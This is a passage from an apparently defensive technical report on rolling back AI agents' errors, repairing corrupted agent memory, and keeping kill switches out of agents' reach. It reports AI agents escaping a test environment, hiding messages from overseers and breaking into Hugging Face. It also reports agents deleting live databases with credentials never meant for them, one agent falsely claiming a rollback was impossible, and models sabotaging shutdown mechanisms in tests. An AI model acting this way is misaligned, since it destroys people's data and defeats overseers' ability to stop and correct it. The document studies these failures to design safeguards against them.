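A saga can be entirely conventional software, but agents choose their steps as they go, so developers may not have written the compensating actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' actions for reversibility, describes two ways to supply them. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the workflow. STRATUS records the actions taken and gives the list to a separate undo agent. *Robust Agent Compensation* argues that SagaLLM's dependence on prompts exposes recovery to the model's errors, including invented facts.

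Checkpoint systems also differ in whether the user or the agent orders a rollback. In Hermes, the user does, and the mechanism is never visible to the model, according to a comment in the source file *Checkpoint Manager*. AgentRewind leaves the rollback to the agent, which makes it a poor safety control but a good way to help an agent finish its work.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. Each time the agent submitted its work, a test program described the first requirement the work had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% when it could also rewind. They then gave the agent another chance at 50 stuck runs, from the same point. The agent rescued 8% of them by carrying on and 30% by rewinding.

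In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were damaged on purpose. A wrong setting overwrote those six with valid files. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

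Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The success rate fell to 65.9% when a rewind did not restore the conversation, to 51.2% when it carried over no notes from the failed attempt, and to 43.9% when it did not restore the files. The last two rates are lower than the rate with no rewinding. Restoring the conversation but not the files leaves the agent in the inconsistent state that *Safe to Resume?* warns about, and an agent without notes may repeat its mistake.

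AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It reloads the earlier part of the conversation from a log instead of running it again, so emails sent before the chosen checkpoint don't go out twice. Emails sent after that checkpoint stay sent, and the agent may send them again when it continues from there unless its notes include a warning not to.

Agents do much worse without a snapshot or a test program. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 moments at which an agent had just made a real mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. It gave 12 models the same history and damaged state, and each had to repair the damage with its ordinary tools. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, protecting other data and finishing the task. In the customer-service tasks, the model also had to tell the user about the error.

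| Help given | Best model corrected the error | Best model recovered completely | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 5% |

*The best model was GPT-6.1-sol. It did not run the 54 tasks that involve personal apps, which only the open-weight models attempted.*

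Telling most models that they had inherited an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Dokme and colleagues carried out a working repair for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 had none, and left the other 57 undecided. On the repairable errors outside the personal-app tasks, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight and many were small, so the averages are a poor guide to the strongest models now in use.

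Finishing the task is also weak evidence of recovery. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some cases. In a separate test, the researchers' software corrected the error before the model resumed, but the model undid that correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. An operator who repairs an agent's damage and then restarts the agent should check the repair again when the agent finishes.

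AgentRewind and SecondChance used different tasks and mostly different models, so their success rates are not directly comparable. AgentRewind's agents had exact copies to return to and a test that showed something was wrong, while SecondChance's agents had to work out the damage and reverse it step by step.

### What still depends on the model

Ordering the rollback from outside takes several decisions away from the model, but not all of them.

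| Part of the recovery | Ordered from outside | Run by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | A person, a test or a monitor | The model, perhaps prompted by a test |
| Choosing how far to go back | The operator | The model |
| Restoring what the checkpoint covers | Conventional software | Conventional software in AgentRewind; the model's own repairs in SecondChance |
| Finding external effects | The effect record and the services' own records | The model, from its history |
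| Compensating for them | Actions written and approved in advance | Actions the model chooses |
| Continuing the task | The model | The model |

It is hard to choose how far to go back, because an error can go unnoticed for much of a run. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error typically entered after 18% of the run, and a further 67% of the run passed before it became visible, so the latest checkpoint will usually already contain the error. The model may also be unreliable at identifying when the error entered. In 72% of those runs, the agents' own messages or observations contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of these cases no agent acted on the evidence.

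If an agent is restored to a checkpoint saved after a manager approved a payment but before the agent made it, the agent chooses its next actions again and may repeat the payment. The operator can prevent this by making each approval valid for one payment and having the payment gateway record when it is used. The gateway then refuses the second payment even though the agent's restored history shows the approval as unused.

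## What survives a shutdown when agents keep memory and leave files behind?

*Persistent state* is anything an agent leaves behind after its session ends. A new session can read the note that led the old one to make a payment, even if the payment gateway rejects a second payment on the same approval. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys research on agents that depend on persistent state. An agent with lasting memory can act on an error months later, whereas resetting it after every task would erase the error along with everything else it had picked up.

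### What outlives the session

Killing an agent's process and rolling back its weights leave most persistent state untouched.

| What survives | How the old behaviour can return | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries and instruction files | The orchestrator includes them in the text it sends to a new session | Start new sessions without them until someone has checked them |
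| Notes and code in shared folders | A later agent reads the note, or an ordinary program runs the code | Compare the folders with a copy from before the agent started |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts a new session with the old task | Disable the timers before killing the session |
| Messages to other agents | The recipient acts on the message or saves it in its own memory | Search the recipients' memory as well |
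| Credentials | Any session that finds a stored copy can use the account | Revoke them at the service that issued them |
| Running child agents | They continue the task and send their results to the next session | End or freeze them |
| Session records used for training | A later weight version learns the behaviour | Keep the records out of training until someone has cleared them |

The items in the first six rows affect an old version of the weights as much as a new one, because a restored model reads the same memory the faulty one read. The owner may not know what that memory contains. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Dash and colleagues of 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorization.

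Code written by an agent can keep running without any model. For example, a script that resends failed orders will keep doing so whenever a timer or another program starts it. Some agents also save *skills*, which are procedures they write down after completing a task so they can repeat it. A new session may apply a saved skill in a situation where it doesn't fit.

Messages can copy one agent's error into another agent's memory. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a wrong account number to an accounting agent, which saves it. Clearing the purchasing agent's memory leaves that copy in place. In its next session, the purchasing agent might ask the accounting agent for the number and receive its own error back as apparent confirmation.

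Of the ways a behaviour can survive a shutdown, training is the hardest to reverse. While the behaviour exists only in session records, people can search for it and delete it. Once a company has trained on those records, the behaviour is part of the weights, and there is no single entry to remove. Methods for making a model unlearn specific data exist, but Ding and colleagues note that when training has several stages, the result depends on their order, so the company needs a full training history. Restoring a weight version from before the training is usually simpler, but it works only if the operator also clears the old notes and memory.

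### Few systems can undo the consequences

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by which of ten stages in the life of stored state they address. Of these, 269 addressed retrieving information and 200 addressed writing it. Only 66 dealt with forgetting, and 27 (about 6%) offered any form of rollback, the fewest for any stage. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

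The survey's count of 27 combines three kinds of rollback. *Internal-state rollback* reverts something the agent has stored, such as a supplier's account number. *Workflow rollback* compensates for a partly finished job, as a saga does. *External-effect rollback* undoes a change the agent has made outside its own system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high for external-effect rollback, which is the hardest kind and matters most.

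The survey covers only a sample of the research, but its searches deliberately looked for work on rollback, deletion and permissions, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain the low count. A larger limitation is that it counts only research papers, while products such as Cline, Hermes and Replit already let users restore files. But restoring files doesn't show which later decisions relied on a bad memory. Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation of several commercial assistants and found a similar gap. Users can view and delete some memories, but the documentation rarely describes how to find other memories derived from a deleted one, or how to reverse an outside action that the deleted memory influenced. In ChatGPT, users delete a saved memory separately from the chat it came from.

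### What a repair needs

If an agent has already copied a false memory entry's content into summaries, plans and other entries, deleting the original leaves those copies in place. In their survey, Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether a change to one entry reaches the entries that depend on it. Scores on two of the benchmark's three tasks were 3% and 1%. Adding a correction beside the false entry is also unreliable. In work by Zhou and colleagues, cited in the same survey, agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they had recalled it.

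A proper repair depends on records that software outside the model made before anyone suspected a fault. For each memory entry, the orchestrator should record who wrote it (the owner, the agent, a tool or another agent) and when, what source it came from, and which earlier entries it drew on. The orchestrator should also log each time a session reads the entry and what the session did next.

When an agent condenses its memory, it has to keep the source of each claim. Otherwise a claim from an unknown web page can become a line in the agent's summary, and nothing in later sessions will distinguish it from something the owner wrote.

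With these records, the operator can trace the false entry forward to everything that depended on it. A decision is not suspect just because it came later in the session. The trace will still include some decisions that the entry did not affect, because a log can show that an entry was in the model's input but not that it changed the output.

The operator should then *quarantine* the suspect entries by moving them to a place where investigators can read them but no session can retrieve them. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence and be hard to reverse if the suspicion proved wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, lists what to record about removing a memory: the trigger, the evidence against the entry, the claims and actions it affected, and the recovery steps. The survey leaves open whether a system can remove bad memories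 and still keep its history auditable. Quarantine partly solves this problem, but it can conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. In that case, the operator could delete the text after the investigation and keep only a record that the entry existed.

Finally, the operator rebuilds the memory from a trusted point before the false entry and can then add back later entries that have sound sources.

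### One false entry and six weeks of consequences

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a false memory can form. A document from a supplier contains a payment instruction that is valid only until June 30. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and so treats a temporary instruction as permanent. An attacker planted the instruction here, but an agent could just as easily lose the date from a genuine notice.

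Suppose the purchasing agent does this on May 30 with a genuine notice from the pump supplier, and the company discovers the mistake on July 20. The entry is accurate for the first month, so nobody notices anything wrong.

| Date | What the agent did | Connection to the false entry | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30 | Saved entry A: "Pay the pump supplier at account 2" | This is the false entry | Quarantine it |
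| June 10 | Saved entry B, a summary: account 2, 30 days to pay | Took the account from A and the terms from the contract | Quarantine it and write a new summary from the original documents |
| July 2 | Sent B to the accounting agent, which saved the account as entry C | Copied from B | Quarantine C in the accounting agent's memory |
| July 6 | Scheduled a payment for the 13th of every month | Took the account from B | Disable the job and create a new one |
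| July 13 | Paid $12,000 to account 2 through the scheduled job | Followed from the job | Ask the supplier and the bank to recover the money |
| July 15 | Ordered 400 more pumps, with 30 days to pay | Read B but used only the payment terms | Keep the order, because the contract supports those terms |

*A hypothetical case.*

If the operator deletes only entry A, the August 13 payment will still go to account 2. Restoring the agent's whole memory to its state just before May 30 would remove A and B, but it would also erase 51 days of other entries, or about 1,000 entries at 20 a day. It would also leave entry C and the scheduled job in place, because they are stored elsewhere.

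In a selective repair, the operator first disables the job and blocks the agent's payments. The operator then quarantines A, follows the records to B and C, and quarantines those too. The orchestrator has the agent write a new summary from the contract and the original notice, and someone checks that it includes the expiry date. Before unblocking payments, the operator starts a test session and checks which account the agent would pay. Changing the agent's memory won't bring back the $12,000, so the repair also needs a compensating action.

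### How well repair works

Two benchmarks that appeared after the June 2026 survey measure recovery from bad memories. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated much of the process described above. Their system traces what depended on the faulty memory and keeps anything with independent support. It then quarantines the other affected memories and reruns only the steps needed to correct the failed answer.

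The 150 test cases covered shopping, travel and customer support, with memories that were planted, out of date, about the wrong user, or distorted by summarizing. The system produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which relied on a language model to judge what needed repair. It also kept every harmless memory and made 41.8% fewer model calls. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. On 50 further cases adapted from longer agent records, the system recovered 68.0%, with a recurrence rate of 5.9%, while the next best method recovered 54.0%.

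Wang and colleagues attribute the higher recurrence on the first set to rerunning fewer steps. Their test for independent support is also lenient, because an entry or plan passes if one clean source supports even part of it. So entry B might survive with the wrong account number because the contract supports its payment terms. For payments, an operator would do better to check each fact separately.

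The recovery rates also assume that someone has already identified the faulty memory and that the agent's software has recorded every dependency. If records were missing, the trace would miss some of the damage.

Chen and colleagues tested a weaker kind of repair, in which the agent cleans its own memory on request. Like a requested stop, this depends on the model. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. After a false memory had taken hold, they gave the agent a neutrally worded request that did not identify the problem entry. A repair counted only if the false content was gone or harmless and every necessary good memory remained. They checked the stored memory itself rather than accepting the agent's claim to have fixed it. Agents succeeded in 56.1% of cases, and changing only the memory system shifted the success rate by as much as 41.3 percentage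 points.

Records of origin also seem more useful than scanning memories for suspicious content. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agents' memory operations, comes with a test that plants 30 false entries in a memory store. The test scores each recovery method as

recovery = H(*E*, *U*) × *R*,

where *E* is how thoroughly the method removes the false entries, *U* is how much useful memory it keeps, *R* is how well it prevents the false entries from returning, and H is the harmonic mean. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does wiping everything. A method that removed every false entry permanently but lost half of the useful memory would score 0.67.

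Content detectors scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. They look for signs of an attack or for leaked secrets, and a plausible falsehood such as a wrong account number contains neither. Recording where each entry came from helped recovery most in the test. The same team developed the format and the test, so independent results would be more convincing.

### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 shows what can happen when a clean-up covers only some of the persistent state. Agents in training and testing could use an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on May 12 one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board that remained after their sessions ended. Willison's *Now we have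 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that a model whose training began on June 11 could read messages that earlier models had left.

Some staff saw early signs of this. One team noticed activity on the message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to a test whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

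Late on July 4, heavy agent activity disabled the service. Over the next two days, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and brought a rebuilt version online. (Willison's timeline, which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates the whole clean-up to July 4.) The rebuild cleared the messages only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or its significance. Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

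The first clean-up dealt with the messages and credentials but left the agents with a shared service and the same model, which OpenAI had trained while the old message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had become more common as training went on. It believes this probably made the model more likely to turn the service into a message board again. If so, the behaviour survived in the model's weights after the messages were gone.

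Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Many joined after OpenAI launched new groups of agents on July 10 and 11. Those agents had no memory of the earlier work and learned about it from the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack, getting out of their test environment and breaking into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the model behind most of the activity, so replacing that model alone would not have shut down the board.

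Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI began investigating on July 19, after an alert about unusual activity inside its systems. That day, agents running on a third model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, which helped the companies recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

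The second clean-up covered much more of the persistent state.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| July 19–20 | The running tests, six groups of containers and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and 311 repositories used for messages |
| From July 20 | Any new run of the test, and the agents' access to the shared service, which OpenAI later removed from their environment altogether |
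| By July 23 | All known work with the main model's family, whose weights OpenAI locked |
| July 25 | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | One more weight version from the same family, which had seen little use |

Even with the whole company involved, finding the last of these weight versions took nine more days. A complete registry of weight versions and where each was running would have made the search easier. Stopping the derived models was a sensible precaution, because they could have inherited the behaviour without reading the board.

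OpenAI has since changed how it watches and stops such tests. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end a test if the people on call don't respond. New rules will set out who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

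OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic for other kinds of incident, since the company has improved its monitoring with this one in mind. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first stopped tests. A 30-minute limit would have removed most of that delay, but the message board and the stored keys would still have been available to the next group of agents.

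## What if an agent can change the systems that stop or restore it?

The agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with key material that nobody had meant to give them. Many companies deliberately give agents comparable access because their work requires it. Amazon (2025) sells one agent, Kiro, as "a virtual developer for your team" and another as an "on-call operational team". An agent that deploys code may be able to replace the orchestrator that runs it. An agent that manages cloud accounts can delete the machines that hold its checkpoints. An agent that repairs outages may reconfigure the gateway that limits it, and one that edits access policies could remove the rights an operator needs to stop it.

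### Accidents, side effects and interference

An agent can accidentally disable a system that stops or restores it, for example by deleting a backup that it mistakes for a duplicate. It can also disable one as a side effect of its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent shuts down a machine that has sat idle for months but is the standby for the kill switch. The agent meant to shut down the machine but was not trying to avoid being stopped. An agent can also disable such a system deliberately, in order to keep running.

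Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* cites evidence, from a risk-management profile published at UC Berkeley, that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. This shows that models can do so under test conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often they would in actual use.

During an incident, the operator often can't tell which of these has happened. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups protects against all three, whatever the agent's reason for deleting them. The design has to withstand deliberate interference, because an agent that wants to avoid a stop may try several routes. A confirmation message that the agent can answer for itself might prevent an accident, but it would not prevent deliberate interference.

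### Four incidents with coding agents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. The project was under a "code and action freeze", but this was evidently only a request to stop, since nothing blocked the agent's commands. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. A user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

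Accounts of an AWS outage in December 2025 conflict. The Financial Times, as summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the outage briefly interrupted one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson confirmed that outage to Reuters, but Amazon denies a second one reported by the Financial Times. In both accounts of the December outage, someone had more access than intended. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, which is a good reason to limit the role's access whether a person or an agent uses it.

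Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) describes how he lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) also covered the case. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" of what exists. He had moved to a new laptop without that file, so when Claude Code ran Terraform, it started creating duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent loaded that file and ran Terraform's destroy command, which now applied to the real site. The agent had announced the command beforehand, and Grigorev allowed it because the reasoning sounded sensible.

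In the fastest loss, on April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was working on a test system when it met a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database, and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had to use a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware confirms that Railway, the cloud provider, later recovered the data.

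| Incident | What made it possible | What allowed recovery | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent doing development work could write to the live database | The platform's own rollback | Separate development and live databases; work on a planning-only mode |
| AWS, December 2025 | A role with broader permissions than expected | Amazon's statement gives no details | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
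| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | One Terraform setup covered two sites, and the agent could run it | A snapshot that AWS staff could find but the customer could not see | Backups outside Terraform; a daily test restore; Grigorev runs every command himself |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with rights over the whole account, in a file the agent could read | Railway's recovery, probably from the backups it keeps offsite | A 48-hour delay on deletions requested by software |

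Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's rights could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, says that every Railway token carried full rights. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent held a credential that nobody had intended for its task.

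At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the request that deleted the data also removed the customer's access to its backups. The data survived because the cloud provider happened to have a copy beyond the customer's control, which a company shouldn't plan on. Grigorev of DataTalks.Club paid for a higher level of support and waited 24 hours, and Crane of PocketOS still had no answer after 30 hours.

Crane's agent also wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as the agent's testimony. The confession is better evidence that the agent's instructions contained those rules than of why the agent broke them, because a model's explanation of its behavior is only another output. As Crane says, such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

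None of these agents disabled a stop mechanism, but the permission that lets an agent delete a live database often also lets it delete a checkpoint store or the orchestrator's settings.

### How to look for a path from the agent to its stop

An operator can look for this problem before an incident by drawing a *dependency graph*, a diagram of what each system needs in order to work:

1. Start with the stop and draw an arrow to everything it needs, such as the staff login system, the network and the store that holds its settings. Do the same for each of those systems until nothing new appears.
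2. Draw a second graph for the restore, including the backups, the keys that decrypt them and the staff who can reach them.
3. Mark everything the agent can change. Include systems it can change indirectly, by deploying code to them or by using any credential it can read.
4. Look for a system that appears both among the things the stop or restore needs and among the things the agent can change.

An agent may be able to disable the stop if it can change anything the stop needs. The agent's access and the stop's dependencies can each be direct or run through other systems.

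Suppose a company has a maintenance agent that repairs outages and adjusts alerts. To stop it, an on-call engineer logs in to a console and sets a gateway to refuse all the agent's requests.

| System | What it needs | Can the agent edit it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop console | Staff login, company network, gateway | No |
| Gateway | Its own rules | No |
| Company network | Its own router settings | No |
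| Staff login | List of on-call engineers | No |
| List of on-call engineers | Settings repository, from which a nightly job rebuilds the list | No |
| Settings repository | Nothing else in this table | Yes, to adjust alerts |

*A hypothetical system.*

The agent can edit the repository that supplies the on-call list. The staff login needs that list, and the console that controls the agent needs the staff login. The agent can therefore change something its own stop depends on, and anyone who checked only the console and the gateway would miss this.

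The agent could break the stop by accident if it reformatted a file in the repository and the nightly job then produced an empty list. It could also break the stop as a side effect of removing unused accounts at someone's request, since an emergency account may go unused for years. Or it could deliberately remove the engineers from the on-call list. Moving that list to a repository that only people can edit prevents all three. The company could also give the console two emergency accounts that do not rely on the staff login, so a fault in the login system would not disable the stop.

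Such loops are easy to miss. GitHub keeps its source code on its own site, and found that it needed the site to be working in order to repair it. It now maintains a separate copy of the code. sysdesign-wiki's *How GitHub uses eBPF to improve deployment safety* (2026) summarises three types of dependency that GitHub identified. In a direct one, a deployment script downloads something from GitHub. In a hidden one, a tool already on the machine contacts GitHub for updates. In a transient one, the script calls another service, which then contacts GitHub. Reading the script reveals only the direct kind, so GitHub also monitors what its deployment programs connect to while they run.

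The on-call list in the example is like a transient dependency, since it appears only when someone follows the chain through another system. Microsoft says one reason security controls fail is that the dependency graph is hard to see, "especially as it changes". An operator should redraw the graph whenever the agent gains a permission or the stop gains a component. Even an up-to-date graph can omit a forgotten credential. At PocketOS, a graph based on the permissions people meant to grant would have shown the agent working safely on a test system.

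### How Facebook lost its repair tools

The same kind of loop can occur without any AI. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. The failure then spread to the tools for repairing it (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's smaller sites run DNS, the system that turns a name such as facebook.com into a server's numerical address. The sites are set up to treat losing contact with the data centres as a sign of a faulty connection, and to stop announcing their location to the internet when it happens. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing their locations. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not reach them.

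Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had failed, and many of their repair tools needed DNS, which also depended on that network. Their separate emergency connection was down too, so they had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed both their entry and their work on the equipment. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that staff were also locked out of internal communication tools. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

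More recent outages followed the same pattern. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disabled the company's test for telling people from bots. Customers had to pass that test to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, so many could not change their settings to work around the fault. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) also reports that the company's own security systems blocked staff from tools they needed.

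Programs can also keep working for a while after a system they depend on fails, which hides the dependency. On May 19, 2026, Google's cloud service wrongly suspended Railway's account (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Customers' programs on other clouds stayed reachable at first because Railway's network had stored the routes to them. The system that renewed those routes ran at Google, so the programs became unreachable as the routes expired. A five-minute test of the backup arrangements might have found nothing wrong. Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but disks, machines and networking each needed separate repair, and the disruption lasted about eight hours. A company that plans to stop an agent by suspending its cloud account should expect a similarly slow restart.

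### Keeping the controls out of reach

The most direct remedy is to put the stop mechanism and the backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot access. This separation fails if the same administrator, login system or developer's laptop controls both accounts. spynetgirl's *Clean Source principle* states that everything a system depends on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. By that rule, an agent should not run on a laptop that holds the credentials for its own kill switch.

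An agent that edits access policies might simply grant itself entry. A *permission ceiling*, set by an administrator above the agent's account, prevents this. The permissions that count are then

effective permissions = granted permissions ∩ ceiling.

If the ceiling excludes deleting backups, the agent can't delete them even if it adds that right to its own role. The ceiling applies only within the provider's own access system, so one set at AWS would not restrict a Railway token. An agent that must sometimes delete old backups needs a way to do so despite the ceiling, and a small program that deletes only expired copies is safer than a general permission to delete backups.

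With *write-once backups*, the storage system blocks all attempts to change or delete a copy before a fixed date. This is stronger than the deletion protection that Grigorev switched on after the loss, which anyone with sufficient rights can switch off with a command. Grigorev accepts this weakness because the extra step still prevents accidents, but it would not stop deliberate interference.

A write-once copy preserves any errors in the data, so copies must be kept long enough that one from before the error still exists when the error is discovered. In the earlier example of the supplier's account number, the company discovered the false memory after 51 days. If its backups had expired after 30 days, every remaining copy would have contained the error. The copies are also useless if the agent can delete the key that decrypts them.

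*Delayed deletion* hides data at once but erases it later, so people have time to object. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions made through its control panel, but its programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, deleted data immediately. A delay helps only if it covers every route to deletion, the agent cannot shorten it, and someone notices in time. With a 48-hour delay, data deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday is erased at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return. Even with a delay, deleting a live database interrupts the service immediately, as it did for the car rental companies.

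With *two-person approval*, the agent can propose a change to the stop mechanism or the backups, but two people must accept it before conventional software applies it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed sign-off from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were too broad because of an error. The approval rule therefore has to apply to the action, whoever requests it. Approvers also need information that does not come only from the agent. Grigorev could have stopped the destroy command but didn't know that the agent had loaded the old state file. Because approval takes time, it is better suited to changing a stop mechanism than to triggering one.

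Staff also need an access route outside the main network, with its own login, address system and power. Facebook had such a route, but it failed along with the main network, so the dependency graph has to include the emergency route. After its outages, Cloudflare audited the tools its engineers need in an emergency and built backup authorization routes for 18 services. Each additional route also gives attackers another way in. Facebook still thought that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery. That tradeoff is harder to accept for a system that stops agents, because the agent may continue to act while engineers try to get in.

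These measures make the agent somewhat less convenient. For example, a maintenance agent that cannot change the login system cannot repair it if it fails overnight. The company can limit this inconvenience by reserving only the systems in the two dependency graphs for people and letting the agent maintain the rest.

### When a model writes the code that stops it

An agent that has no access to a running stop mechanism may still have written the mechanism's code. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure covers all kinds of code, so it doesn't show Claude's share of any stop mechanism. But a company where a model writes that much of the code would have to deliberately keep it from writing the code for its own controls.

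Code written by a model can contain an ordinary mistake, such as a gateway that allows requests when its settings file is missing. It can also contain a shortcut the model took to pass a test, or a weakness the model added on purpose. Reviewers may be unable to tell which kind of flaw they have found, but they can fix it either way.

*Independent review* means someone other than the author compares the code with a written description of what it should do. Suppose each of two reviewers finds a certain kind of flaw 70% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If both are copies of the model that wrote the code, they may overlook the same things, and both could miss the flaw as much as 30% of the time. A person or a different model gives more protection than a second copy, although two models trained on similar data may also miss the same flaws.

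Cloudflare uses AI reviewers to check its entire codebase against a set of engineering rules. One rule bans a coding shortcut that makes a program crash on unexpected input and that contributed to the November outage. People also review any code that appears to break a rule. This works well for keeping known mistakes from returning but is weaker against flaws that no rule describes.

Review is more convincing when the code is small, as Anderson argued in 1972. A company can keep the code that refuses requests and revokes credentials to a few hundred lines and have people read all of it. It can also prove properties of that code by machine, as Dobrin and Chmiel did for their circuit breaker. The proof holds no matter who wrote the code, but people still have to check that it proves the property they need.

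Approved source code is not yet a running program. A build server turns the source into the file that machines execute, and an agent that administers that server could change the result. *Reproducible builds* make such a change detectable:

1. Reviewers approve the source code and record its hash.
2. Two teams build the program separately, on machines that the agent cannot reach, with the same specified tools.
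3. They compare the hashes of the two files. If the build is reproducible, the files are identical.
4. The machine that runs the stop accepts only a file with that hash.

A match is strong evidence that the program came from the approved source, but not that the source is correct. A flaw that the reviewers missed will appear in both copies. If both teams use the same compromised build tools, they will get the same compromised program.

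A kill switch's settings need the same protection as its code. Both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages began with configuration changes that reached its whole network within seconds because they skipped the staged release required for new software. Even a kill switch with reviewed and reproducible code would be useless if the agent could edit the list of agents the switch covers. The signed release should therefore include the settings.

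An agent that writes a change to the shutdown system should not have permission to install it. People can install the new version alongside the old one and keep the old one working until the new one has stopped a test agent.

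## How can anyone know that a stop will work?

Stopping a test agent when a kill switch is installed shows that the switch works that day. The switch may then sit unused for a year, and it can break in that time. For example, the credential it relies on can expire, a team can move some agents to a gateway the switch doesn't cover, or an administrator can remove an emergency account that looks abandoned. Because nobody uses the switch in normal operation, these faults cause no symptoms until someone needs to stop an agent.

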